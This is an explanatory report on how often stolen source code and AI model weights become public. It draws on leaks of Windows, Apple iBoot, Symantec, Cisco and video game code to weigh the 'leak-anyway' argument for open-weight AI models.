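# How often stolen source code and AI models become public

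## The question and the argument behind it

Stolen copies of secret software or trained AI models can end up anywhere from a single private computer to a public download page. Early in 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA only to a handful of invited academics, as The Star's *How AI made Mark Zuckerberg popular again in Silicon Valley* (2024) recounts, and within about a week the model's weights were on a public forum. Other stolen technology has stayed for years with the one company or government that took it.

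How often stolen source code and AI models become public matters to a dispute about AI policy. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and others keep them secret. One argument for publishing is that secrecy will fail anyway because somebody will steal the model and it will spread. This depends partly on what thieves do with what they take, and software thefts from before AI models were worth stealing provide some evidence about that.

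### Source code and model weights

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. A company that sells software usually keeps it secret and ships a compiled version, which computers can run but people can decipher only with great effort. Anyone who has the source code can search it for security flaws, build a modified version, or learn how a competitor solved a problem.

Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. The training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it with further training. Users of a closed-weight model such as Anthropic's Claude send their requests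 to a service that the company oversees, so the company can watch for misuse and ban accounts. The developer of an open-weight model deliberately lets anyone download the weights, and users can remove the safety constraints on their own hardware.

"Open-weight" and "open-source" differ slightly in meaning. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone may download under some licence. Many people reserve "open-source" for models whose developers also share the training data and the code, which few do. The distinction also applies to theft, since copying an AI company's source code does not give a thief its models.

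Source code and weights are both computer files. Copying them takes little effort and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Weights can be much larger, though. A million lines of code at forty characters a line take up about 40 megabytes, less than many short videos. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It fits on a one-terabyte memory stick, but sending it over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 18 hours. A company that monitors its network is more likely to notice a transfer of that size than one of 40 megabytes.

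Stolen source code and stolen models also differ in the hardware that a thief needs. A programmer can read source code on any laptop and can often compile and run it there too. A large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory of the processors running it, and 810 gigabytes of weights need eleven data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. Storing each number in four bits instead of sixteen reduces the total to about 200 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, but that is still several times what a graphics card for games can hold. A contributor to Slashdot's *What Is the Future of Open Source AI?* remarked in 2024 that few in the world had the expertise and infrastructure for a model of 123 billion parameters, let alone 405 billion. Small models need less hardware. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and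 Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, can run on a personal computer. So when a very large model becomes public, anyone can download it, but only people who own or rent enough hardware can use it directly.

The owner's options after a theft also differ between source code and AI models. A software company can fix the flaws that thieves might find in its code, replace any passwords and keys the code contained, and move its customers to a new version. A games studio can block old versions from its servers. These steps don't destroy the stolen copy, but much of its value to a thief depends on other people running the product, and the owner keeps some control over that. Stolen model weights work on their own and the owner can't update them, so the model will work the same way in five years as it does today.

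A stolen model loses its lead over time. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones, and he thinks this gap has held for several years. If he is right and someone steals a leading model today, a similarly capable open-weight model will be available in roughly six months, whatever the thief does.

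A company can also imitate a closed model's abilities without stealing the model, through distillation. It asks the model many questions, collects the answers and trains a different model on them. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accuse China-based AI companies of doing this to American models. Distillation does not belong in a count of stolen models because the company never obtains the original weights.

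### What can become of a stolen copy

In this count, theft means taking a copy without the owner's permission, either by breaking in or by misusing access the owner had granted. Each theft falls into one of four categories, based on what happens next.

Public release means that anyone who looks can download the material for free. A working link on an open forum is enough, even if only a few hundred people follow it. Limited circulation means that people sell or share the material only within a closed group, such as the customers of a criminal marketplace or a circle of collectors. Private use means that only the thief or the party the thief serves, such as a rival company or an intelligence service, has the material.

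The fourth heading, unknown, is for thefts whose aftermath nobody has established. A recent intrusion shows how little information outsiders may have. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators traced the first to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes Fireworks's later admission that, for a limited set of accounts, it had found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models". The wording leaves open whether the intruders copied any model and, if they did, what they have done with it since.

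Copies can also move from one category to another. Collectors may pass material among themselves for years before one of them posts it, so a label of "limited circulation" or "private use" is reliable only for the date on which it was assigned. Extortion groups exploit this possibility by stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the owner pays.

Accidental publication needs to be counted separately. It happens when the owner exposes the material by mistake, for instance by shipping a product with the source code still attached. The result for the public may be the same as after a theft, but no thief had to choose between publishing and keeping quiet, so these cases are not evidence about how thieves choose. LLaMA is a borderline case. Meta deliberately gave the weights to people it had approved, and the copy on the forum appeared against its wishes but without any break-in.

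### From single cases to a rate

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a whole class of past cases. A forecaster looks it up first, then considers what is special about the case at hand. For example, a doctor who knows that one in ten patients with a certain symptom has a certain disease starts from one in ten and adjusts. Memorable cases are a poor substitute for a base rate because a leak that millions of people downloaded is easier to recall than a theft that stayed in one company's laboratory.

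To predict whether a model will leak, a forecaster has to estimate separately whether anyone will steal it, whether the thief will publish it, and how soon. The chance that a theft makes a secret model public within some period is the chance of the theft multiplied by the chance that publication follows in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 50 percent chance of being stolen. If nine in ten thieves publish, the chance that the theft makes the model public is 45 percent. If one in ten does, it is 5 percent. Two people who agree about a company's security could therefore still disagree ninefold about the risk of a public leak.

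The chance of theft depends on a particular company's defences and its attackers' skill, both of which change from year to year. Past thefts of operating systems, games, industrial secrets and hacking tools can help predict what thieves will do with their copies and how long they will take. Timing matters because AI models keep improving. With open-weight models six months behind the frontier, a leak one week after a theft gives the public a model it could not otherwise have had, but after two years free models have probably overtaken the stolen one.

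The publication rate is the share of thefts that end in public release within a stated time. A list of cases doesn't give this rate directly, for two reasons. First, anyone can see a public release, but a quiet theft may never come to light, and the share of private thefts that outsiders ever learn about, the detection rate, is itself uncertain. Second, a thief who has kept a copy private so far may still publish it, so it is too early to know how recent thefts will end, a problem statisticians call censoring.

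### The leak-anyway argument

The leak-anyway argument holds that withholding a model's weights achieves little, because thieves will take and spread them regardless. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gives one of the fullest versions in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the developers of the most capable models. Howard argues that the full model can do more than any restricted service built on it, so if AI becomes very powerful, everyone who cares about money or power will want the weights. He describes the weights as "just a bunch of numbers" that anyone who has them can easily copy and give to friends for free. He adds that plenty of people know how to get such files out of a company through blackmail, bribery or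 social engineering (tricking employees into giving access). He concludes that proliferation is "impossible to control" because digital information is so easy to smuggle out and copy.

Howard considers theft only one way to obtain a model. He estimated in 2023 that a large company or a government could train its own for about $100 million, and he says volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train one together. He fears a division into "haves" and "have-nots" rather than a world where everyone has the stolen model. The haves would be big companies, governments, organised crime and anyone who gets a copy from a friend or from darknet sites where hackers distribute the weights. The rest of society would have only a narrow, supervised service. Most of this is private use and limited circulation, though distribution on darknet sites comes close to public release. Howard also expects the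 haves' advantage to grow, because people with full access can study and retrain the weights and so build the next model faster. Alexander doubts the advantage would grow. He thinks someone with today's weights can use a model but cannot improve on it the way a leading laboratory could, and that the danger would be greater if AI consisted of algorithms "that could simply leak".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the case a year later in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a post published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. He was responding to people who wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China. According to South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead*, he replied that "this will not work" and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. He wrote that America's adversaries are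 "great at espionage" and that stealing "models that fit on a thumb drive" is relatively easy. He expected that if models were closed, a handful of large companies and America's geopolitical adversaries would have the best AI and everyone else would go without. His argument concerns theft by foreign states and does not depend on their publishing what they steal.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, but did not repeat the point about theft. He argues there that many people and companies with capable AI will check one another, and that a single holder of it would be dangerous however good its intentions. In the interview behind Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others raise. His closest remark to the point about theft is that innovations in AI are "quickly copied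 and absorbed within months", but he is describing competition between companies. He goes on to call even a two-month lead incredibly valuable.

Others have repeated the older claim. The bluntest version is in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the venture capital firm's blurb for a podcast episode with its co-founder, which says that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that "keeping secrets was always a delusion". The phrase is the blurb's own wording, not a quotation from Horowitz. Alexander reports a looser version among supporters of open weights, who adapt a slogan from the American gun debate, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". They argue that bad people will get hold of such models regardless, and that good people need them for defence. "Regardless" can cover many routes besides theft, including a developer in another country choosing to publish a model. The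 need for defence also appears in a letter of July 2026, in which more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, according to CBS News.

Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, believes theft is easy but draws the opposite conclusion, and wants mandatory background checks and much stricter security. He said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, and warned that Beijing could steal models at any time. He gave no proof, and NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* presents the claim as his belief. The companies take spying seriously enough to train their staff against it, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The article also covers the arrest of an OpenAI employee over a recording device in a conference room. Prosecutors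 charged him under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets.

The argument is that somebody will steal the weights of any model worth having. The copy will then reach the people the developer wanted to keep it from, while the model is still well ahead of anything they could download legally. Withholding the weights would therefore add little safety, and it would deprive honest users of the model's benefits, including the means to defend themselves.

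How much publication matters depends on who might misuse the stolen model. A rival state whose intelligence service steals the model has it whether or not anyone else ever sees it. A lone criminal or a small terrorist group that could not rob an AI company gets the model only if a more capable thief publishes it, sells it or gives it away.

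## Windows source code, 2004 and 2020

Large amounts of Windows source code became public in February 2004 and again in September 2020. Both times a smaller group seems to have had the files first, so the leaks offer some evidence about how code passes from people with special access to the public.

### February 2004: Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000

On Thursday 12 February 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code for Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 were on the internet. According to *Experts Ponder Fallout From Windows Code Theft* (Fisher, 2004), the files apparently began circulating early that week on file-sharing networks that hackers used, and then someone posted them to a handful of websites. Kaspersky's *The Windows source code leak* (2004) dates the website copies to the day before Microsoft's announcement.

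People who opened the files soon found signs that they came from Mainsoft, a Californian company that had held a licence to Windows source code since 1994. *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (Mook, 2004) reported that there were 30,915 files, dated 25 July 2000, and that they apparently came from a Linux computer at the company. Chris Wysopal of the security firm @Stake told Fisher that Mainsoft had probably put the code on a badly secured machine that somebody then broke into. Mainsoft's chairman promised to cooperate with the investigation but did not explain how the code got out. None of these accounts dates the theft, but if the date on the files is right, it happened at most three and a half years before the leak.

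The 2004 leak covered only a small part of Windows. Directions on Microsoft (2004), a research firm that follows the company, described leaked components such as the browser Internet Explorer 5.0 and reported Microsoft's view that nobody could build a working copy of Windows from them.

Microsoft (2004) said the leak did not come from a breach of its network, or from the programmes through which it shares source code with customers, partners and governments. It worked with the FBI and sent letters to people who had downloaded the code, warning them that they were breaking the law. It also set up alerts on several file-sharing programs, so that anyone who searched for the code saw a similar warning.

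Experts disagreed about how much harm would follow. Ken Dunham of the security firm iDefense told Fisher that he expected the leak to bring many more vulnerabilities to light that year, while Wysopal pointed out that people were finding severe flaws in Windows anyway. Within days of the leak, BetaNews' *First Exploit Surfaces from Leaked Windows Code* (2004) described a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer with a specially made image. Whoever reported the flaw said they had found it by reading the leaked code. Microsoft replied that it had already found the flaw itself and fixed it in the latest version of Internet Explorer, so attackers could use it only against people who had not upgraded.

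William Genovese, a Connecticut man, offered a copy of the code for sale on his website on the day Microsoft learned of the leak. His price was $20, according to Out-Law. An investigator working for Microsoft bought a copy that month, and an undercover FBI agent bought one in July. Genovese went to prison for selling the code, which other people were giving away. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hacker Sentenced to 24 Months in Federal Prison* (2006) attributes the original theft to "other individuals", whom it does not name.

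### September 2020: Windows XP and Windows Server 2003

On 24 September 2020, a user of the message board 4chan who went by "billgates3" posted a torrent of about 43 gigabytes of files they had collected. Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked, Posted to 4chan* reported that the collection mixed newly leaked code, including that of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, with material from previous leaks. People who download a torrent share pieces of the files with one another, so the owner of the code cannot remove the files by shutting down one website.

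*Source Code of Windows XP, Server 2003 leaked* (Paganini, 2020) quotes the poster's explanation that "hoarding information for oneself and keeping it secret is an evil act". The poster claimed to have gathered the code over the previous few months, and said that source code for several Microsoft systems had been circulating among hackers for years. SecurityWeek's *Source Code of Windows XP, Server 2003 Allegedly Leaked* quotes a similar claim from 4chan that the files had been "going around privately for many years now". These anonymous claims are the main evidence that the code circulated privately for so long. The reports trace the code no further back than the torrent, so it is unclear who first took it, when, or whether that person had lawful access.

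The 2020 code was much more complete than the 2004 code. An American IT technician known as NTDEV tried to compile it and described the results to Cimpanu for *Windows XP leak confirmed after user compiles the leaked code*. Central parts of XP compiled easily, and the programs NTDEV tried seemed identical to the retail versions. But many drivers were missing, and so was Winlogon, which handles logins. The Server 2003 code was closer to complete, and NTDEV got a working installation after substituting some files, including Winlogon.

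Microsoft told Tom's Hardware only that it was "investigating the matter". NTDEV's videos of the compiled systems disappeared after Microsoft made a copyright claim, according to Endicott's *Windows XP leaked code compiled into working OS to prove authenticity*.

Most of the harm discussed was hypothetical. Palo Alto Networks' *Windows XP, Server 2003 Source Code Leak Leaves IoT, OT Devices Vulnerable* warned that 11 percent of the medical imaging devices in its data still ran XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. The company sells protection for such devices, and its warning cites no attack that used the leaked code. The code was also of little use to honest programmers. OSnews doubted that serious developers on ReactOS or Wine, two projects that legally recreate parts of Windows, would want anything to do with it.

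### Symantec, iBoot and Cisco IOS

In three other cases the approximate date of the theft is known, which makes it possible to measure the delay before publication.

Hackers stole source code from the security company Symantec in 2006. According to Fox Business' *Anonymous Hackers Tried to Blackmail Symantec for $50,000*, the company learned only later exactly what they had taken. In January 2012 a hacker called YamaTough, whose group had ties to the Anonymous movement, claimed to have code for many Symantec products. YamaTough then negotiated by email with an undercover agent posing as a Symantec employee. On 6 February the hacker demanded $50,000 within ten minutes, according to Dark Reading's *Extortion Plot Behind Anonymous Release Of pcAnywhere*.

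Symantec never paid, and the code for pcAnywhere, a program for controlling a computer remotely, appeared on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. TechCentral.ie's *Symantec braces for further source code leaks* (2012) reported that 376 computers were offering complete copies by the next morning. Code for Norton AntiVirus 2006 appeared later. The code was published five to six years after it was stolen. It is unclear who had it during that time, or whether YamaTough took part in the original theft.

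The iBoot case is the best documented example of limited circulation. iBoot is the part of the iPhone's operating system that checks the software when the phone starts. *How a Low-Level Apple Employee Leaked Some of the iPhone's Most Sensitive Code*, an article from the technology site Motherboard preserved in a mailing-list post (Farber, 2018), is based on interviews with people who had held the stolen code. A low-level Apple employee, also described in the article as an intern, took the code in 2016. The employee had no grudge against Apple, but friends who worked on jailbreaking (removing Apple's restrictions from iPhones) wanted the code for their security research. Five people received it.

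Members of the group said they had never planned to let the code spread further. One of them was afraid of Apple's lawyers and also thought attackers could use the code against iPhone users. About a year later, somebody in the group gave a copy to an outsider. By the autumn of 2017, people unconnected to the original friends were showing off screenshots of the code in a chat group. Soon afterwards someone posted a download link on Reddit, where an automatic moderator removed it and hardly anyone noticed. On 7 February 2018 another copy appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, and this time the news spread within hours. GitHub took the code down after a legal notice from Apple, according to MacRumors' *iPhone source code leaked by Apple employee* (2018).

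The interval was therefore between one and a little over two years, depending on the month of the theft and whether the short-lived Reddit link counts. The employee had also taken other internal Apple code, which was not in the GitHub leak.

Source code for Cisco's Internetwork Operating System (IOS), which runs the company's network equipment, became public within days of being stolen. American prosecutors alleged that Philip Gabriel Pettersson, a Swede who was 16 at the time, broke into Cisco's network on 12 and 13 May 2004. Someone using the name "Franz" then shared a link in an online chat channel. A Russian security site downloaded the files and posted about 13 megabytes on 15 May, according to Vumetric's *Theft of Cisco source code stirs fears of security threat* (2004), and removed them three days later at Cisco's request.

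The site published less than 2 percent of the 800 megabytes the thief had reportedly taken. iTnews' *Swedish hacker indicted for Cisco attack* describes the sample in the chat channel as proof that the break-in succeeded, and adds that it is not known whether Pettersson used the code to look for flaws. The prosecution moved to Sweden in 2010.

| Code | Copy taken | First public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
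| Windows NT 4.0 and 2000 | Unknown, files dated July 2000 | February 2004 | At most 3½ years |
| Windows XP and Server 2003 | Unknown | September 2020 | Unknown, "many years" by an anonymous claim |
| Symantec pcAnywhere | 2006 | February 2012 | 5 to 6 years |
| Apple iBoot | 2016 | Late 2017 (Reddit), February 2018 (GitHub) | 1 to 2 years |
| Cisco IOS (a small part) | 12–13 May 2004 | 15 May 2004 | 2 to 3 days |

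### Lawful access and long delays

Two of these five leaks began with someone who was allowed to have the code (Mainsoft and the Apple employee), two began when outsiders broke into Symantec and Cisco, and the origin of the XP code is unknown. A sixth case resembles the Mainsoft and Apple leaks. *Windows 10 Source Code Leaked* (Morris, 2017) reports Microsoft's June 2017 confirmation that a portion of the Windows 10 source code had leaked. That portion belonged to a kit that Microsoft gives hardware makers to help them write drivers. Lawful access is therefore a common starting point, though six cases are too few to say that it is the usual one.

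Unlike the Apple employee, Mainsoft was probably a victim itself. The effect on Microsoft was the same, because Microsoft's network security could not protect a copy on another company's computer. Each partner that receives the code adds another place where somebody can steal it.

The delays are harder to interpret. iBoot shows that a small group can keep code to itself for about a year and then lose control of it, without any member deciding to publish. Part of the explanation is that publication becomes more likely as more people get copies. If each holder independently had a 5 percent chance per year of making the code public (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 23 percent with five holders and 92 percent with fifty. Each new holder may also care less about the original group's reasons for secrecy.

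One person or many may have held the Symantec code during the five or six years before it was published. Someone classifying known thefts in 2010 would have found no publication to record, and might not have listed the theft at all.

### What the code was still worth

In most of these cases the code lost value as it aged, and some of the people who held it were counting on that. One of the original recipients of the iBoot code told Motherboard that the group had tried to keep it from leaking until it was old. The published version was from iOS 9, which was then about two years old. Apple said that the security of its products did not depend on keeping source code secret, although Motherboard thought the code could still help researchers find flaws.

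Symantec told people not to worry about Norton AntiVirus 2006, but it took the pcAnywhere theft seriously even though the code was about six years old. Old code remains useful to attackers as long as people run software that contains it. *pcAnywhere users* (Zdrnja, 2012) reports that by 25 January 2012, before the code was public, Symantec had released a patch and security advice for pcAnywhere users. The company also warned users to disable the program, according to SiliconANGLE's *Symantec Code Leak Happens Where Sidewalk Ends in Law Enforcement Sting Attempt* (2012).

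Leaked Windows code can stay relevant for a very long time because new versions inherit code from old ones. *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025* (Suiche, 2026) reports an AI agent's audit of the code leaked in 2004, which found flaws that Microsoft was still patching as late as March 2025. Other researchers had already reported those flaws, so the audit is evidence that a careful reader could have found them in the leaked code, but not that any attacker did.

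Because XP was old, only about 1 percent of personal computers still ran it in 2020, but Microsoft was no longer routinely fixing its flaws, so any newly discovered flaw would probably stay unfixed. Khalili adds in *Windows XP source code reportedly discovered online* that if hackers really had passed the code around for years, they had probably already searched it for weaknesses. Publication would then have given little to those hackers and much more to people who had never been able to get a copy.

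If Scott Alexander's six-month estimate is right, a stolen AI model that stayed private for as long as iBoot did would lose its lead before it was published.

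## Video game source code, from Half-Life 2 to Grand Theft Auto V

Thieves have taken source code from many video game studios, and players follow these thefts closely, so the aftermath is often documented. In 2003, code stolen from Valve, the studio behind Half-Life, was available for public download about three weeks after the break-in. Code stolen from Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, became public after fifteen months, and people reportedly traded it privately before then.

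### Half-Life 2, 2003

An outsider got into Valve's network about a year before the company released *Half-Life 2*. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted an account that Valve's co-founder, Gabe Newell, posted on a fan site. Valve compared the traffic on its mail server with Newell's travel schedule and worked out that somebody else had been reading his email since about 11 September 2003. Shortly afterwards his computer began to misbehave. Valve confirmed that its source code had leaked, and by 3 October the programmer Simon Willison was discussing the consequences in *Outlook not so good* (Willison, 2003), which called the break-in the most serious targeted one he had ever read about. That was about three weeks after the first sign of the intruder that Newell mentioned, so the real interval between the theft and the leak may be a little longer.

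The intruder was a German hacker, Axel Gembe. According to *Development of Half-Life 2* in Combine OverWiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, he took the source code, about 1,300 maps and a playable version of the unfinished game. The public could therefore play the unfinished game as well as read its code. A Techgage writer recalled downloading the code at the time because it was hard to resist after fans had waited so long for the game.

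In an apology to Valve, which Kotaku Australia reprinted, Gembe called it his favourite developer and said he would have loved "to just stay and watch you do your thing". If that is true, he would have been content to keep his access secret, and the theft might have stayed private for much longer. He also tried and failed to get a job at Valve. American authorities indicted him for a separate matter, flooding the systems of two American businesses with traffic in 2003.

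Valve said the leak did it great financial harm. Techgage's writer doubted this, because the finished game sold extremely well and won more than 100 Game of the Year awards. Good sales are weak evidence either way, since nobody knows how many copies Valve would have sold without the leak. Willison reported a more specific worry that cheaters would take apart the new game's software and ruin online play.

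More of Valve's code has come out since. In 2020 someone posted a 2017 version of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* on 4chan, and a complete 2017 copy of *Half-Life 2* became public the same year. International Business Times' *Massive 12 Terabyte Valve Leak Exposes a Decade of Unreleased Games* (2026) reported in August that a far larger archive of the company's development files had surfaced. It is unclear how that archive left Valve, so it is too early to count it as a theft.

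### Grand Theft Auto V, 2022 to 2023

Arion Kurtaj, a British teenager in the extortion group Lapsus$, broke into Rockstar in September 2022 while on bail for other hacking. He was staying in a hotel for protection from rival hackers, according to The Straits Times' *British hacker who leaked Grand Theft Auto VI footage*. The police already had his computer, so he used a phone, a Bluetooth keyboard, a mouse and a Fire Stick, which streams video to a television (Mint, *GTA 6 hacker Arion Kurtaj, who breached Rockstar with Amazon Fire Stick*, 2026).

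Kurtaj logged in to Rockstar's internal chat and threatened to publish the source code of its next game, *Grand Theft Auto VI*, unless the company contacted him within 24 hours. TechSpot reported that he wanted a five-figure sum. Rockstar did not engage with him, and he posted 90 clips of the unfinished game, nearly an hour of footage, on an online forum. Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, got most of the clips taken down by sending copyright complaints to the sites hosting them. The police arrested Kurtaj within days.

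The hackers claimed to have the source code of *Grand Theft Auto V* and *VI* and a test version of *VI*, according to Vumetric's *GTA 5 source code reportedly leaked online a year after RockStar hack* (2023). After Kurtaj's arrest, people went on sharing the code for *V* in private groups on Discord and other messaging apps, according to Gfinity Esports' *The entire GTA V source code leaks online*. Insider Gaming reported secret transactions but gave no price and named no buyer. Tech4Gamers' *Complete GTA 5 Source Code Out in the Wild After New Leak* reported that part of the code had already leaked in November 2023.

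On 21 December 2023 a judge sent Kurtaj to a secure hospital indefinitely. Three days later somebody called "Phil" posted links to the *Grand Theft Auto V* source code in a Telegram channel. According to SC Media, which describes Phil as another member of Lapsus$, the accompanying message suggested that the leak was retaliation for the sentence. *GTA 5 Source Code Leaked After September Hack on Rockstar* (Truță, 2023) instead attributes the leak to unknown people. TechSpot relayed a different account, in which the link first appeared in a Discord message. Someone quickly removed it, but other people shared the files through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities.

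At first it was hard to tell whether the leak was real. SiliconANGLE tried to authenticate it on Christmas Day and failed (*GTA V source code allegedly leaked*, 2023). The best evidence it found was a claim by vx-underground, an account on X, to have spoken to the person responsible. Other outlets soon described the contents in some detail, including employees' email addresses and files from *Bully 2* and *Midnight Club 5*, which Rockstar never released.

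According to Tech4Gamers, the only *Grand Theft Auto VI* material in the leak was a Python script, a small program. Kurtaj had threatened in 2022 to publish that game's source code. When a court sentenced him in November 2026, days after the game went on sale, press reports still described this only as a threat. The same break-in therefore seems to have made the code of a ten-year-old game public, but not the code of the unreleased game, if the hackers really had it. The newer code was presumably more valuable, so a thief's decision to publish may not depend simply on the value of the material.

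In August 2023 a jury found that Kurtaj had carried out 12 offences, three of them blackmail, according to The Independent's *Jury finds teenager responsible for computer hacking spree*. The jury did not rule on his guilt because psychiatrists had judged him unfit to stand trial. In January 2026 a court decided that he could leave hospital and face the original charges. He pleaded guilty to six charges on 16 November, and a week later the judge sentenced him to seven years but released him the same day because of time already spent in detention, according to Help Net Security's *GTA 6 hacker sentenced to seven years and released the same day* (2026). Prosecutors left seven more charges on file, according to International Business Times' *Gta 6 Hacker Arion Kurtaj Walks Free Despite Seven-Year Jail Sentence* (2026). One of the six charges was for having a mobile phone in prison, and the others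 dated from his hacking up to September 2022. He was in custody when Phil posted the code.

Rockstar told the court in 2023 that recovering from the hack had cost $5 million and taken thousands of hours of staff time, according to TechSpot's *18-year-old hacker behind GTA VI leak sentenced to life*, but the judge in 2026 put the cost at $1.5 million, excluding wider commercial consequences. The leaked footage clearly did not ruin *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which made $3.79 billion in retail sales on its first day.

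### Thefts from other studios

Volunteers maintain an online list of commercial games whose source code has become available, with a short note on how each became available. Some notes have no references and few include the thieves' asking price, but the list has approximate dates for several thefts. In many of these, the thieves copied data and also used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment.

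| Owner | When taken | What became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 2008 | *Heavenly Sword* code, 2016 | About 8 years |
| Capcom | 2020 | Code for at least three games, 2020 | Under a year |
| Crytek | By 2020 | *Crysis 3* code, locked archive in 2020, password in 2024 | About 4 years |
| Nintendo | Not established | Code for games and consoles, 2020 | Unknown |
| CD Projekt | 2021 | *Gwent* code, February 2021; *The Witcher 3* code, 2024 | Under six weeks for *Gwent*, about 3 years for *The Witcher 3* |
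| Electronic Arts | By 2021 | *FIFA 21* code and the Frostbite game engine, 2021 | Unknown |
| Insomniac | December 2023 | *Spider-Man 2* code, December 2023 | Under a month |
| Game Freak | By 2024 | Code and other data from Pokémon games, 2024 | Unknown |

The Electronic Arts files totaled 751 gigabytes, nearly as much as the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model. The Valve archive of 2026 was about fifteen times as large as those weights. So files as large as a big AI model's weights can leave a company and spread among hobbyists.

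Crytek and CD Projekt lost control of their code in stages. A ransomware group released the *Crysis 3* code in 2020 as a password-locked archive, and few people noticed until the password became known four years later. The *Witcher 3* thieves also released a locked archive, in 2021, and released the password when they reappeared in 2024. In the years between, anyone could have a copy of the file but not read it. The code counts as public here only from the release of the password, but the slow part of distribution was already over by then, because a thief who has spread a locked archive only has to post the password to publish its contents.

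The CD Projekt thieves also put the *Witcher 3* code up for sale. The volunteers' list records it as sold but gives no buyer or price. A thief's claim to have sold code at auction is poor evidence, because a thief who found no buyer has good reason to claim a sale anyway. The reported trade in *Grand Theft Auto V* code has the same weakness. In both cases the code later became available for free, so even a real sale would not have kept it private.

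In May 2025, early versions of the fighting game *Guilty Gear Strive* leaked, and a 122-gigabyte archive of its source code later appeared on torrent sites. Code for the first *Crysis* appeared on a web forum in January 2026, and code for a re-release of *Metal Gear Solid 2* on 4chan that April. The notes contain no explanation of how any of these files left their owners. 24tv.ua's *Хакеры похитили данные GTA 6 и угрожают Rockstar*, a less reliable source, reports that someone posted 120 gigabytes of material from a cancelled game in the Metro series. It names Russian hackers as suspects, mainly because the files were on a hosting service popular in Russia.

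No source code has so far become public from other recent break-ins. In April 2026 the extortion group ShinyHunters threatened to publish data from Rockstar. Computer Weekly's *‘Grand Theft Auto’ publisher Rockstar hit by hackers again* (2026) reported Rockstar's statement that the intruders had reached only a limited amount of "non-material company information". The group got in through an outside supplier of analytics software. In October Warhorse Studios, the Czech developer of *Kingdom Come: Deliverance*, confirmed a break-in but had not yet said what information the hackers might have obtained, according to Antipov's *Создателей Kingdom Come взломали. Хакеры добрались до внутренних данных студии* (2026). If the hackers copied source code, they could still keep it, sell it or publish it.

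### Code that stayed in small circles

Some stolen game code stayed within a limited group for years, or never clearly spread beyond one. The oldest example on the list is *Empire*, a strategy game from 1977. Someone got past the security of a computer at Caltech and copied the game's source code. People then passed it from hand to hand, changed it and adapted it to other computers. This was long before most people had internet access, so the code could hardly have been released to the general public.

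In 2003 a Chinese hacker obtained the source code of *Lineage II*, an online role-playing game, and sold it to someone who used it to run unofficial servers. The FBI shut these down in 2007. The buyer had a reason to pay for the code, because it let him offer a game that otherwise required the owner's servers. He also had a reason to keep it private, since competitors could have used a free copy to do the same. The list's account of the theft mentions no free download of the code.

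The *Star Wars Galaxies* code also began in a closed group, after a former employee of Sony Online Entertainment gave it to some former players in 2013. By 2014 it was available online, and players later used it to run free public servers. As with Apple's iBoot, a group that wanted the code for its own purposes kept it for about a year before someone shared it more widely.

Outsiders know about the *Lineage II* and *Star Wars Galaxies* groups partly because somebody ran servers. Fans of *Trespasser*, a 1998 dinosaur game, obtained its source code by unknown means and used it to make unofficial patches. A collector who kept stolen code on a hard drive and told nobody would leave no such trace. Even the known cases of limited circulation are therefore biased towards groups that built something visible with the code.

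Code that people found rather than stole gives a rough idea of what enthusiasts do with a private copy. In February 2017 someone paid $2,551.99 for a development computer from the bankrupt publisher Acclaim that held the code of *Turok: Dinosaur Hunter*, and the code became public eighteen months later. The code for *Columns*, a Sega puzzle game, was found in 2006 and became public in 2010. A disc with the Macintosh code of *Hexen* sold on eBay in October 2024, and the code has reportedly not appeared online, though the list gives no reference for that. Some of these people waited years even though they faced less legal danger than a hacker would.

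### Why games leak so visibly

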